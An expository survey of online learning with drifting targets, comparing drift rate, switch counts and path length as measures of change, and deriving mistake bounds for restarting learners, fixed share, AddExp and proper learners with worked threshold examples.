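# Learning a drifting target online: mistake bounds and label costs

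## Online prediction, and three ways to measure a changing target

In online learning, a learner sees examples one at a time, predicts a label for each, and gets feedback only after predicting. There is no separate training phase. A spam filter works roughly this way, putting each new message in the inbox or the junk folder, where the user may later correct the choice. Theorists judge such a learner by the number of mistakes it makes over the whole sequence. The classical results bound that number, assuming that one unchanging rule produces every correct label.

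In practice the rule often changes. Spammers find new tricks, faces age, and a sensor's output drifts as its components wear. Researchers who study drifting targets keep the same game but let the correct rule change during it. They want to know how many mistakes the learner must make and, because correct labels often take money or somebody's time to obtain, how many labels it must request. No useful guarantee is possible if the rule can change without limit, so the results depend on how the change is limited. Researchers mainly limit one of three quantities: the probability that consecutive rules disagree, the number of times the rule changes, or the distance the rule travels.

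### The protocol

In round t, the learner receives an example x_t from a set X, called the domain, and predicts its label, 0 (no) or 1 (yes). It then receives the correct label y_t and may revise its hypothesis before round t+1. A mistake is a round in which the prediction differs from y_t. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, set out these steps in the form that most later work follows. In his version the feedback is only whether the prediction was right, which is enough to determine y_t because there are two labels.

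A second version of the protocol also counts label requests. The learner still predicts in every round, but it sees the correct label only if it requests it. In both *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution* (Yang, 2011) and *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015), the learner predicts first and then decides whether to request the label. A learner that requests few labels can be wrong for a long time without finding out, and those mistakes still count.

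The target in round t is the rule that gives the correct label, written h_t because it may change from round to round. The learner does not know the target, but it does know a set of rules called the concept class. The problem is realizable when every target is in this class and every label agrees with that round's target. In the agnostic setting, labels may be noisy or come from a rule outside the class, so the fair benchmark is the smallest error that any rule in the class achieves.

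Realizability guarantees less when the target moves. Even if every label is correct in its own round, there may be no single rule that fits the last fifty labels, because several targets produced them. Drift therefore looks much like noise to a learner that tries to explain its recent data with one rule.

Thresholds on a line are the simplest class that shows all of this. A threshold at position τ labels every point at or above τ yes and every point below it no. On 1,023 ordered points there are 1,024 thresholds, one for each point where the yes labels can start and one that labels every point no. In the continuous version, the domain is the interval from 0 to 1, and a threshold can be at any position in it.

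Some analyses assume that the examples are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. Others let an adversary with full knowledge of the learner's method pick them, and require the guarantee to hold for every sequence. The adversary is mostly a way to get guarantees without assumptions about the data, but in some settings no fixed distribution is plausible. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses the adversarial protocol for programs that check a language model's reasoning, because the checker's verdicts can influence what it has to check next.

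### What a learner can guarantee when the target stays put

Suppose first that the target never changes and the class is finite. The halving algorithm keeps a version space, the list of rules that agree with every label so far, and predicts whatever the majority of the list predicts. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, because those rules predicted the wrong label. The target is never removed, so the list always holds at least one rule. The algorithm therefore makes at most log₂|C| mistakes on a class of |C| rules.

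On the 1,023 points this gives at most 10 mistakes, and an adversary can force all 10. It starts with point 512, where 512 of the thresholds give yes and 512 give no. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary can declare it wrong and still have 512 thresholds consistent with its answers. It then moves to the middle of the surviving range and repeats, leaving 256, then 128, and so on down to one. This works against any deterministic learner, so the optimum is exactly 10, and binary search attains it. Daga and Ramu (2026) state in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that the optimum for c thresholds is log₂ c, rounded down.

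Two features of the bound matter once labels cost something or targets move. First, it doesn't limit when the mistakes occur, so an adversary can show point 1 a million times and only then start its binary search. Second, Littlestone observed that the bound still holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes. The guarantee therefore doesn't need the labels from correct rounds, but a learner that has to pay for labels cannot tell which rounds were correct without paying.

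Halving is not always optimal. Littlestone gave a small example with nine rules on eight points. Each of the first five rules answers yes on only one point, a different one of the first five. The other four rules all answer no on the first five points and yes on point 6, and each labels points 7 and 8 in a different one of the four possible ways. If point 6 comes first, five of the nine rules answer no, so halving answers no. If the truth is yes, the four remaining rules allow two more mistakes on points 7 and 8, for a total of three. A better learner answers yes on point 6. If that is wrong, only the five single-point rules remain, and the learner can make just one more mistake. If it is right, the learner can make at most two mistakes on later points. The total is at most two in either case. Halving does worse because it counts the rules on each side, and a large set of rules can be easier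 to learn than a small one.

The right quantity to compare is the Littlestone dimension, L, which is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that the class shatters. Each branching point in the tree holds an example, with a left branch for the answer no and a right branch for yes. The class shatters the tree if, for each path from the root to the bottom, some rule in the class gives exactly the answers along that path. An adversary with a shattered tree of depth L can force L mistakes. Starting at the root, it presents the example, declares the learner's answer wrong, and follows the branch for the opposite answer, repeating this until it reaches the bottom. Some rule in the class is then still consistent with every answer it declared.

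Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm matches this. For each new example, it splits the version space into the rules that answer yes and the rules that answer no, and predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one. Otherwise both parts would have the old dimension, and joining their two trees below the current example would make a tree one level deeper, which contradicts the definition. So the algorithm makes at most L mistakes, and no deterministic learner has a better worst case. In *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, Chase and Mehalel (2026) give the exact count for a game of T rounds as the smaller of T and L, and note that random predictions can improve on the best deterministic learner by at most a factor of two.

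The algorithm's predictions need not match any rule in the class. For example, if each rule answers yes on exactly one point, the algorithm starts by answering no everywhere, which no rule in the class does. Chase and Mehalel proved that a randomized learner restricted to rules from the class can always keep its expected number of mistakes to the order of L log T, and that for some classes no such learner can guarantee a lower order.

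L is hard to compute in general, and exact values are known for only a few natural classes. Daga and Ramu found the value for intervals, the rules that give a yes between two endpoints. Their formula gives 18 for intervals on 1,023 points, compared with 10 for a single threshold. They found that the obvious method (wait for a yes, then binary-search each endpoint) can make one more mistake than necessary for about half of the domain sizes below 100,000.

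The Littlestone dimension L is the right measure against an adversary. For random examples, the relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because one point can get either label, but with two points, the lower can never get yes while the higher gets no. Any d points that the class can label in every way also give a shattered tree of depth d, with the same point at every branching on a level, so d never exceeds L.

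L can exceed d by any amount. On the continuous line d is still 1, but L is infinite. There is a further point between any two positions, so the adversary's binary search never ends, and it can force a mistake in every round even if the target never moves. The same class is easy to learn from random examples. If the examples are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, then after n draws the expected distance between the nearest examples on either side of the threshold is at most 2/(n+1). Only a new example between those two can cause a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at most about 15. More generally, Yang records an expected number of mistakes of order d log T for T random examples with a fixed target, for a learner that also requests few labels when the class is favourable.

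### Letting the target move

All these proofs assume that the target never leaves the version space. Suppose the learner on the 1,023 points has narrowed its list to the threshold at 300, and the target then jumps to 700. The next example at point 500 has the label no, which contradicts the only remaining rule and leaves the list empty. A learner that ignores the contradiction and stays with 300 is wrong on 400 of the 1,023 points from then on.

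Helmbold and Long (1994) give a short argument in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* that no method can cope with arbitrary change. If an adversary tosses a fair coin in each round to choose between the rule that always answers yes and the rule that always answers no, past rounds give no information about the current one, and every learner is wrong half the time on average.

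The early papers differ mostly in the limit they put on this adversary. In Littlestone's mistake-counting model, which he regarded as essentially one that Barzdin and Freivald had studied in 1972, the target stays fixed. In 1989 Littlestone and Warmuth analysed a voting scheme in which no rule's weight can fall below a floor, so a rule with a bad record can regain influence when the target changes. Helmbold and Long reported that the scheme's mistake bound grows by about a factor of k when the target changes k times. They saw no easy way to extend this to a target that might move in every round.

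*Learning Time-varying Concepts* (Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, 1990) considers both kinds of limit. In one model, each target lasts for some minimum number of rounds on average, and the learner keeps a sliding window of its most recent examples. In the other, the target may change every round but only slightly. In the case worked out for the second model, examples are spread uniformly around a circle and the target is a half-circle, which the adversary rotates so that consecutive targets disagree on at most a fraction γ of the points. Even though the learner is given the exact target after every mistake, its mistake rate against the worst adversary is about the square root of 2γ/π. With γ at one ten-thousandth, that is a mistake in about 0.8% of rounds, some 80 times the rate at which the target moves. The target moves a little further from the learner's hypothesis each round, and the learner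 can't detect this until an example lands where the two disagree.

Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, developed a general theory of slowly moving targets for any class with a finite VC dimension. Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues (2010), in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, credit them with the first model of concept drift, although Kuh and colleagues worked on much the same question a year earlier. For many of their main results, Kuh and colleagues let the adversary see the random examples that the learner had already seen, while Helmbold and Long made it fix the whole sequence of targets before the first draw. This difference affects what one can prove.

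### Drift rate, switches and path length

The drift rate, Δ, belongs to the setting with random examples. Let P be the fixed distribution of the examples. The sequence of targets has drift rate at most Δ if, for every round t,

P(x : h_t(x) ≠ h_{t+1}(x)) ≤ Δ.

The probability that two consecutive targets label a random example differently is at most Δ. As Helmbold and Long pointed out in 1991, the same distribution generates the examples and defines both how fast the target moves and the learner's error. For thresholds with uniform examples on the interval from 0 to 1, the disagreement between two targets is the distance between their positions. This isn't true of other distributions. If half of all examples fall between 0.50 and 0.51, moving the threshold from one of those points to the other produces a disagreement of 0.5. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 produces none if no example ever falls between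 them. Hanneke and colleagues set a separate limit Δ_t for each round, which allows an occasional large jump in a target that otherwise changes little.

The number of switches, k, counts the rounds in which a different target replaces the old one, no matter how much the two differ. The k switches divide the sequence into k+1 stretches, each with a fixed target. This definition needs no distribution or geometry, and it applies to any class and any way of choosing the examples.

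Path length, written P_T in many papers and P from here on, requires a way to measure the distance between targets. It applies to linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of an example's features and answer according to its sign. If u_t is the target's weight vector in round t, the path length is the sum over all rounds of ‖u_{t−1} − u_t‖, the distance between consecutive vectors. *Tracking the best hyperplane with a simple budget Perceptron* (Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, 2007) calls it the total shift. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) had already compared a learner with a predictor that may change in every round, with a penalty for each shift. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) traces the name path length to Zinkevich's 2003 work on the broader problem of online optimization.

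A threshold at τ is also a linear classifier, with features x and 1, weights 1 and −τ, and the sign of x − τ as its answer. If the threshold moves by 0.01, so does the weight vector. But multiplying all weights by a positive number multiplies the path length by that number without changing any answer, so path length is meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed. Cavallanti and colleagues fix the scale by measuring the targets' hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y u·x), with labels y written as +1 and −1. This loss is zero only when the answer is right and the score u·x is at least 1 in size. Under the weights 1 and −τ, an example at distance 0.01 from the threshold has a score of size 0.01, so it incurs a loss of 0.99 even when the answer is correct. Bringing that loss to zero requires multiplying the weights by 100, which makes each movement of the threshold add 100 times as much to the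 path length.

### The same threshold under the three measures

The measures give different results even when the target moves in very simple ways. Suppose the examples are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the target changes at most 1,000 times, and we compute path length with the plain weights 1 and −τ.

| Movement of the threshold | Switches k | Drift rate Δ | Path length P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
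| One jump from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Creeps from 0.1 to 0.9 in 1,000 equal steps | 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| Jumps between 0.1 and 0.9, ten times in all | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| A coin toss in each round puts it at 0.5 or 0.5008 | about 500 | 0.0008 | about 0.4 |

The single jump and the slow creep have the same path length, but the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. Measured by the number of switches, the jump is easy and the creep is very hard, because a target that changes in every round leaves no stretch in which to learn. Measured by drift rate, the creep is easier, because a limit of 0.8 on the disagreement allows almost any change, while a limit of 0.0008 allows only a small one. The 2026 paper *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* similarly notes that cutting the sequence at the switches does not help when only path length is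 bounded, because the comparator may move by a tiny amount in every round.

The drift rate Δ also differs from k and P because it measures change per round, while they are totals. As the game gets longer, the average number of mistakes per round can fall towards zero if k stays fixed, but generally not if Δ stays fixed. Crammer and colleagues explain that a learner that knows the target perfectly at time t may still err at time t+1, because the target can move in between, and that this uncertainty does not shrink with experience. The three measures therefore lead to different forms of guarantee.

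The last row shows why drift rate needs random examples. A learner that always uses the threshold 0.5 errs with probability at most 0.0008 per round, so it makes fewer than one mistake on average in 1,000 rounds. If an adversary instead picks 0.5004 as the example every time, the label is yes when the threshold is at 0.5 and no when it is at 0.5008. The label is then a coin toss, and every learner makes 500 mistakes on average. Crammer and colleagues use a version of this argument for hyperplanes to show that limiting the target to small moves does not by itself help the learner against an adversary who controls the examples.

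The path length P is only about 0.4, but a bound that adds hinge loss and path length still allows the 500 mistakes that the adversary can force. The example lies 0.0004 from the threshold in every round, so the target with unscaled weights has a hinge loss of almost 1 per round, or nearly 1,000 in total. Scaling the weights up by 2,500 removes the loss but raises the path length to about 1,000.

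Some models combine these measures. Crammer and colleagues start from a relation that specifies which pairs of rules are near each other (for thresholds, those at most some γ apart). The target may then move between near rules in every round, and only larger moves count as shifts. With γ at 0.001, the slow creep has no shifts and the single jump has one. The distribution need not be fixed, but in every round it must give low probability to the examples on which any given pair of near rules disagrees. This rules out the trick with 0.5004 but otherwise lets the distribution change completely from one round to the next.

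### When the examples change and the target does not

The distribution of the examples can also shift while the target stays fixed. Yang studied this case, with a learner that predicts first and then decides whether to request the label. Suppose the threshold is at 0.5 and the examples at first all fall below 0.2, so every label is no. When the examples later move to the region between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner starts making mistakes again, much as it would if the target had moved. But the old labels all remain true, so the learner only has to add to what it knows. A moving target would make some of them false, and the learner would have to decide which to discard.

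For the 1,023 points with a fixed target, the movement of the examples hardly matters, because the bound of 10 mistakes holds for any sequence. On the continuous line, where L is infinite, the number of mistakes depends on how the distribution moves. Yang recalls that limiting the change between consecutive distributions is not enough to keep mistakes low. The distribution can slowly shift its weight into smaller and smaller regions where the learner is still unsure, as in the adversary's binary search, and the number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Yang therefore requires all the distributions to come from a totally bounded family, meaning that for any desired accuracy some finite list of distributions approximates every member. An example is the family of densities on the unit interval whose slope stays below a fixed limit. The distribution may then keep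 changing forever, but eventually each new distribution is close to an earlier one, and the learner's mistakes grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

A third family of models, which Crammer and colleagues trace to Bartlett, covers both kinds of movement. In round t the pair (x_t, y_t) comes from a joint distribution D_t, and the total variation distance between D_t and D_{t+1} is at most Δ. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) define drift this way in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. Helmbold and Long's drift rate is the special case in which the distribution of the examples stays fixed and only the target moves. The total variation distance is then exactly the probability that the two targets disagree. The difference is largest for the event "x is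 a point on which the two targets disagree, and y is the old target's label for it", which has that probability under the old joint distribution and zero under the new one.

The converse fails because the joint distribution also moves when the examples shift or the label noise changes. A small movement in total variation also does not imply a small movement of the weight vector. Ma and colleagues note that when the examples are uniform on a sphere, a small change in the joint distribution keeps consecutive weight vectors close together, and earlier algorithms for drifting linear classifiers relied on this. Without such an assumption, the vectors can be far apart even when the distributions barely differ. Similarly, moving a threshold across an empty gap from 0.1 to 0.9 adds nothing to the drift rate but adds 0.8 to the path length.

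## Targets that switch a limited number of times

Suppose an adversary picks the examples, the learner sees every correct label, and the target switches at most k times. The guarantees for fixed targets hold on each stretch between switches, but the learner is not told when a new stretch begins. Because the labels are correct, it can easily infer this from contradictions among them.

### Restarting after a contradiction

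The learner runs Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which makes at most L mistakes on a fixed target. When a label contradicts every rule left in the version space, the learner discards all its labels and restarts with the whole class. The rounds from one restart to the next form a batch, which ends with the contradicting round.

In a batch that ends in a restart, some rule fits every label until the last round, so the learner makes at most L mistakes before that round, as with a fixed target. In the last round, all the remaining rules give the same answer, and the label contradicts it. The learner also gives that answer, because it predicts the label of the part with the larger dimension and the other part is empty. It therefore makes at most L + 1 mistakes in the batch.

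The batch must also contain a switch. If the target had stayed the same from its first round to its last, that target would fit every label and there would be no contradiction. Since batches do not overlap, at most k of them end in a restart. The batch still running when the game ends costs at most L. The total is therefore at most

k(L + 1) + L = (k + 1)L + k.

The learner needs to know neither k nor the number of rounds T, and T does not appear in the bound.

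A switch does not always cause extra mistakes. Suppose the learner on the 1,023 points has narrowed the threshold to somewhere between 257 and 512 when the target jumps from 300 to 450. No earlier label contradicts the new target, so the search continues towards 450. A jump from 300 to 700 can go unnoticed for a long time if no example falls between the two positions, but it causes no mistakes during that time.

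The same argument works for any method that makes at most M mistakes on a fixed target, with M in place of L. This is useful because the Standard Optimal Algorithm is often impractical. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) recall in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* that even approximating L within a constant factor is computationally intractable in general. Restarting only requires a test of whether some rule fits the labels since the last restart. A learner that can access the class only through such tests can still guarantee a finite number of mistakes per batch, but that number grows exponentially with L. Attias and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, even if the test also returns a rule that fits. Thresholds avoid this problem because the version space is always a range, so the learner only has to store its two ends.

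On the continuous line L is infinite, so the restart bound is infinite too. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that researchers usually read Littlestone's theorem as a negative result for this reason. On a grid, L grows only logarithmically with the number of points. A million points give L = 19, and the bound for five switches is 119 mistakes.

### What the adversary can force

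For the lower bound, the adversary walks down a shattered tree of depth L, forcing L mistakes as it would with a fixed target. The rule at the end of the path is the target for those L rounds. The adversary then returns to the root and walks down again to get the next target in the same way. With k + 1 walks, it needs at most k switches and forces (k + 1)L mistakes, provided the game has that many rounds. If the learner randomizes, the adversary can toss a fair coin for each label, which forces half as many mistakes on average.

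For thresholds on the 1,023 points, L = 10. With k = 5, the adversary can force 60 mistakes, and the restarting learner makes at most 65. The difference of 5 is one mistake for each contradiction.

In this example the learner can avoid the five extra mistakes by keeping the contradicting example as the first example of the new batch. Any label on any point rules out at least one of the 1,024 thresholds, and the remaining 1,023 or fewer have Littlestone dimension at most 9. The learner then makes at most 11 mistakes in the first batch, 10 in each of the next four and 9 in the last, for a total of at most 60. Each completed batch still corresponds to a different switch, because the target must have changed after the batch's first example.

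For other classes the adversary can force the full (k + 1)L + k mistakes. One example is the class of rules that answer yes on exactly one point, which has L = 1, when there are plenty of points. The adversary shows new points, always declaring the learner wrong, until the learner answers no. The declared yes then determines the target. The adversary keeps showing that same point, still declaring the learner wrong, until the learner answers yes. Declaring no at that point takes one switch and leaves the new target open, so the adversary can repeat the process with new points. It forces at least one mistake in determining each of the k + 1 targets and one more at each of the k switches, for a total of at least 2k + 1.

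The restart bound follows so directly from Littlestone's theorem that it seems to have no standard source. Similar published results take other forms. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011), for example, observes that if a learner's extra loss is at most R on every stretch of rounds, its extra loss against a comparator with k switches is at most (k + 1)R. "Switch" can also mean a change of label along the line, which Daga and Ramu count regardless of the order in which the examples arrive. Their intervals can serve as the class in the restart bound, which puts the number of mistakes between 108 and 113 when L = 18 and the target switches five times.

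### One wrong label

Suppose the learner has settled on the threshold at 300, and somebody mislabels point 500 as no. This contradicts the only remaining rule, so the learner restarts although the target has not moved, and it may need ten mistakes to find 300 again. Keeping the mislabeled example after the restart is worse, because it rules out 300 until the learner restarts again.

If e labels are wrong, each completed batch must contain a switch or a wrong label, so at most k + e batches can be completed. The mistake bound becomes (k + e + 1)L + k + e, where a mistake now means disagreeing with the label shown. In the threshold example, each wrong label raises the bound by 11. With five switches and 100 wrong labels in 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1,165, while somebody who knew all the targets would disagree with the labels only 100 times. The learner could wait for several contradictions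 before restarting, but it would need to know roughly how many labels are wrong to choose that number.

### Tracking the best expert

The learner can instead reduce a rule's weight when it errs, rather than eliminate the rule. This approach comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice, where an expert is any source of predictions. Here each of the 1,024 thresholds is an expert. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) compares its algorithm, fixed share, with the best partition in hindsight, which cuts the sequence into k + 1 segments and uses the best expert for each.

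Fixed share keeps a weight p_j for each of N experts. The weights start at 1/N and always add up to 1. In each round the learner draws an expert at random, with the weights as probabilities, and copies its prediction. Once the label is known, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a learning rate, and rescales so that the weights, now written v_j, add up to 1 again. Then it takes a fraction α of every weight and distributes the total equally:

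new p_j = (1 − α)v_j + α/N.

Herbster and Warmuth wrote the sharing step differently, but Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) note in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* that both versions give exactly the same algorithm.

Without the sharing step, the learner would be very slow to adapt to a switch. If the target stays at 300 for 1,000 rounds and the examples are spread evenly, the threshold at 700 is wrong about 390 times. After a switch to 700, the threshold at 300 would have to make about 390 mistakes before the two weights were equal again. Sharing keeps every weight at or above α/N. With N = 1,024, α = 0.0005 and η = 1.1, the new target's weight catches up after at most about 13 rounds in which the new target is right and the old one is wrong. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, interpret the step as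 a belief that in each round the target stays the same with probability 1 − α and is otherwise redrawn from all the experts.

The mistake bound comes from comparing two estimates of the total weight, leaving out the rescaling. Suppose the wrong experts hold a share w of the total in some round. The learner then errs with probability w, and the total shrinks by the factor 1 − (1 − e^(−η))w. Many expected mistakes therefore mean a small final total. But the total cannot be smaller than the weight of the best partition's experts. That weight starts at 1/N, loses a factor e^(−η) for each of the partition's M* mistakes, keeps at least a fraction 1 − α in a round without a switch, and is at least α/N of the total after a switch. Taking logarithms gives

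expected mistakes ≤ (ηM* + B)/(1 − e^(−η)), with B = (k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound for any losses between 0 and 1, which here becomes

expected mistakes ≤ M* + B/η + ηT/8.

B is about 85 when N = 1,024, k = 5, T = 10,000 and α has its best value, k/(T − 1). Their bound is then about 650 mistakes more than the best partition makes. The bound with M* in the numerator is tighter when few labels are wrong. The next table uses that bound with the best η for each row. M* is set to the number of wrong labels, which is how many mistakes the true targets make. All mistakes are counted against the labels shown, including the wrong ones.

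| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Restart bound | Fixed-share bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65 | 85 |
| 10 | 175 | about 120 |
| 100 | 1,165 | about 290 |
| 500 | 5,565 | about 850 |

Restarting has the better guarantee only when almost all the labels are correct. With 500 wrong labels, its bound exceeds the 5,000 mistakes expected from random guessing.

### Where the number of rounds enters

The restart bound does not depend on T, but both fixed-share bounds do. In the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the term ηT/8 adds η/8 per round because the bound allows arbitrary losses between 0 and 1. They note that this term disappears for exp-concave losses, such as squared error on a bounded range.

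The dependence inside B is harder to remove. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, explain such terms by the number of bits needed to write down the best partition. In the example, naming six thresholds takes 60 bits. Specifying when the five switches occur takes almost as many, because there are about 8 × 10^17 ways to choose five out of 9,999 rounds. The total is just under 120 bits, and B converted to bits is 122. The restarting learner does not need the bits for the switch times because a contradiction proves that a switch has happened. When labels can be wrong, a contradiction is much weaker evidence of a switch.

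For exp-concave losses, *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* cites a lower bound of order (k + 1) log T on the worst-case extra loss. When the loss per round is at most 1, Herbster and Warmuth's variable share method can replace T with M*, the loss of the best partition, which gives an extra loss of order k log N + k log(M*/k). Bousquet and Warmuth explain that the method takes little weight from an expert with a small loss, since a small loss suggests that no switch is under way. This helps if the best partition makes few mistakes. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, M* grows in proportion to T, and the extra loss again grows logarithmically with T.

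Unlike the restarting learner, fixed share needs values for α and η, and the best values depend on k, T and the number of wrong labels. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method that tunes α automatically for logarithmic loss. Tuning α this way adds the same loss as estimating the bias of a coin from its tosses, but the memory needed grows with the number of experts times T.

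When recent performance matters, a learner can instead choose its parameters for a stretch length. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share, tuned for stretches of up to τ rounds, makes at most √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)) more expected mistakes on any such stretch than the best single expert for that stretch, wherever the switches fall. For the 1,024 thresholds and τ = 1,000, this bound is about 86 mistakes.

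### When only part of the rule changes

Counting switches treats a small change in the target like a complete replacement. This can be wasteful for disjunctions, which are true if at least one feature on a list is present. For example, a spam filter might block any message that contains one of five words from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are about 8 trillion such lists, and halving finds the right one with at most 42 mistakes. If the spammers replace one of the words, a learner that restarts may make another 42 mistakes, even though the other four words are unchanged.

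Auer and Warmuth (1998) measure change by the number of features added to or removed from the list. They adapt Winnow, Littlestone's 1988 method, which keeps one weight for each feature instead of one for each possible list. When the disjunction is fixed, Winnow's mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of features. The adapted version keeps this logarithmic growth, and its bound increases with the number of features that change, so replacing one word adds much less to the bound than learning five. The algorithm also tolerates wrong labels, in that its bound is relative to the best sequence of disjunctions. In some cases, lower bounds match the leading constant of this upper bound.

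### Returning to an earlier target

Restarting also throws away old targets that may come back. If a threshold alternates between two positions a hundred times, a learner that restarts after each switch keeps searching for positions it has already found. Blum and Chalasani (1992), in *Learning switching concepts*, studied an adversary that switches the target between two disjunctions without negated features. With high probability, their randomized algorithm keeps the number of mistakes plus queries below the number of switches plus a fixed polynomial in the number of features, so each additional switch raises the bound by only one.

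Bousquet and Warmuth study the general case, in which the comparator switches k times among a pool of m experts, where m is much smaller than both k and N. Yoav Freund had posed this as an open problem. The pool has to be specified only once, so a bound based on the number of bits should include about m log N for the pool and only log m for each segment.

Their algorithm changes where the shared weight goes. Fixed share in effect mixes the current weights with the uniform starting weights. Bousquet and Warmuth mix them with the weights from all past rounds, so an expert that did well long ago keeps more weight than one that never did. In the version with the best bound, the weights from d rounds ago get a share proportional to α/d. For logarithmic loss, and leaving out the terms in α that both bounds share, the cost of choosing experts falls from (k + 1) ln N to

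m ln N + k ln((T − 1)(m − 1)/k) + k ln ln(eT).

The saving depends on the number of experts. With T = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 2, using 1,024 thresholds as the experts gives 700 for fixed share and 707 for the new method, so there is no improvement. With about a million thresholds, the figures are 1,400 and 721. Locating the earlier round in which the returning expert did well still adds to the new method's figure, so the method helps only when this adds less than finding the expert from scratch would.

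Their experiments on artificial data show the same trade-off. With 20,000 experts, 1,400 rounds and three good experts taking turns over seven segments, fixed share lost about the same amount after each switch, while the new method lost less whenever an earlier expert returned. In another run, ten experts took turns in three cycles. Fixed share did slightly better in the first cycle, when every expert was new, and the new method did better afterwards, although each expert had been out of use for 1,800 rounds. When 200-round segments favoring one expert alternated with 50-round segments favoring another, fixed share did worse than a method that never shares weight, because 50 rounds were too few for the second expert's weight to recover. Under the new method, that weight rose a little further in each short segment, and after five of them it could recover within one.

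The full method stores the weights from every past round, N × T numbers in total, but Bousquet and Warmuth give an approximation that stores only on the order of N log T. Finding the best partition in hindsight is harder. They prove that deciding whether a partition with no loss exists, for a given k and m, is NP-complete. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) applies the same comparator to problems where the learner chooses a point from a continuous set, and studies how small a computationally efficient method can keep its extra loss.

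### Experts that learn

Listing every rule as an expert is practical for a thousand thresholds but not for most classes. The experts can instead be learning programs, but then someone has to choose which data each one learns from. Koolen and van Erven give an artificial example with ten segments of 100 outcomes, where the outcomes in each segment rise steadily from zero at one of two rates. An expert that learned from all the data lost so much more than a copy that learned only from its own segment that they plotted the losses on a logarithmic scale. Starting a new copy of every expert in every round would allow for any segmentation, but the running time would grow with the square of T. They avoid most of this extra computation for experts that are hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random from round to round.

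AddExp, from Kolter and Maloof's *Using Additive Expert Ensembles to Cope with Concept Drift* (2005), predicts by a weighted vote of its experts and multiplies the weight of each one that was wrong by β. It adds an untrained expert only if the vote itself was wrong, and gives it γ times the total weight. All experts then train on the new example. This is close to restarting, except that the old experts stay in the vote.

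The proof again follows the total weight. When the vote is wrong, at least half the weight was on wrong experts, so even with the new expert the total falls to at most (1 + β + 2γ)/2 of its previous value, and β + 2γ must be below 1. Meanwhile the expert added at the start of a segment keeps at least γβ^m of the total at that time, where m is the number of mistakes it makes on the segment. AddExp therefore makes at most

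(m ln(1/β) + ln(1/γ)) / ln(2/(1 + β + 2γ))

mistakes on the segment. The number m is what the base learner would achieve if it saw this segment alone, so the result does not require a realizable target.

With the Standard Optimal Algorithm as base learner on the 1,023 points, m is at most 10 when the labels are correct. Setting β = 0.35 and γ = 0.02, which is close to the best choice, gives at most 39 mistakes per segment, compared with 11 for a completed batch of the restarting learner. Kolter and Maloof prove that no choice of β and γ brings the bound below 2m. They call this a serious weakness when the base learner errs 20% of the time, because the bound then allows a 40% error rate. The factor of 2 arises because the vote is deterministic, so an adversary can make it wrong by misleading learners that hold only half the weight. They also analyse a version that predicts a number between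 0 and 1, and using that number as the probability of answering 1 removes the factor.

AddExp may add an expert in every round in which it errs. Kolter and Maloof show that the bound still holds if the oldest expert is deleted whenever the number of experts exceeds a limit, as long as that limit is at least the bound for one segment, which is 40 here. Choosing the limit requires knowing in advance how many mistakes the base learner can make on a segment. For a realizable class, L provides this number, but in practice it may be impossible to obtain.

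### Learners that must choose a rule from the class

The Standard Optimal Algorithm may predict using a rule outside the class. Chase and Mehalel point out that this is sometimes unacceptable, for example when the rules are the moves available to a player in a repeated game. A learner is proper if it always uses a rule from the class.

A deterministic proper learner can make far more mistakes than an improper one. Suppose again that each rule answers yes on exactly one point. Whatever rule the learner chooses, the adversary shows its one yes point and labels it no, so the learner errs in every round until the points run out. The Standard Optimal Algorithm answers no everywhere and makes at most one mistake. Choosing at random helps a proper learner, but it still makes more mistakes than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. If there are T/ln T points, drawing uniformly from all the rules in every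 round leads to up to ln T expected mistakes. Drawing only from the rules consistent with the labels so far leads to about ln(T/ln T), because the chance of a mistake rises as fewer rules remain. For T = 10,000, the first method makes about nine mistakes and the second six or seven.

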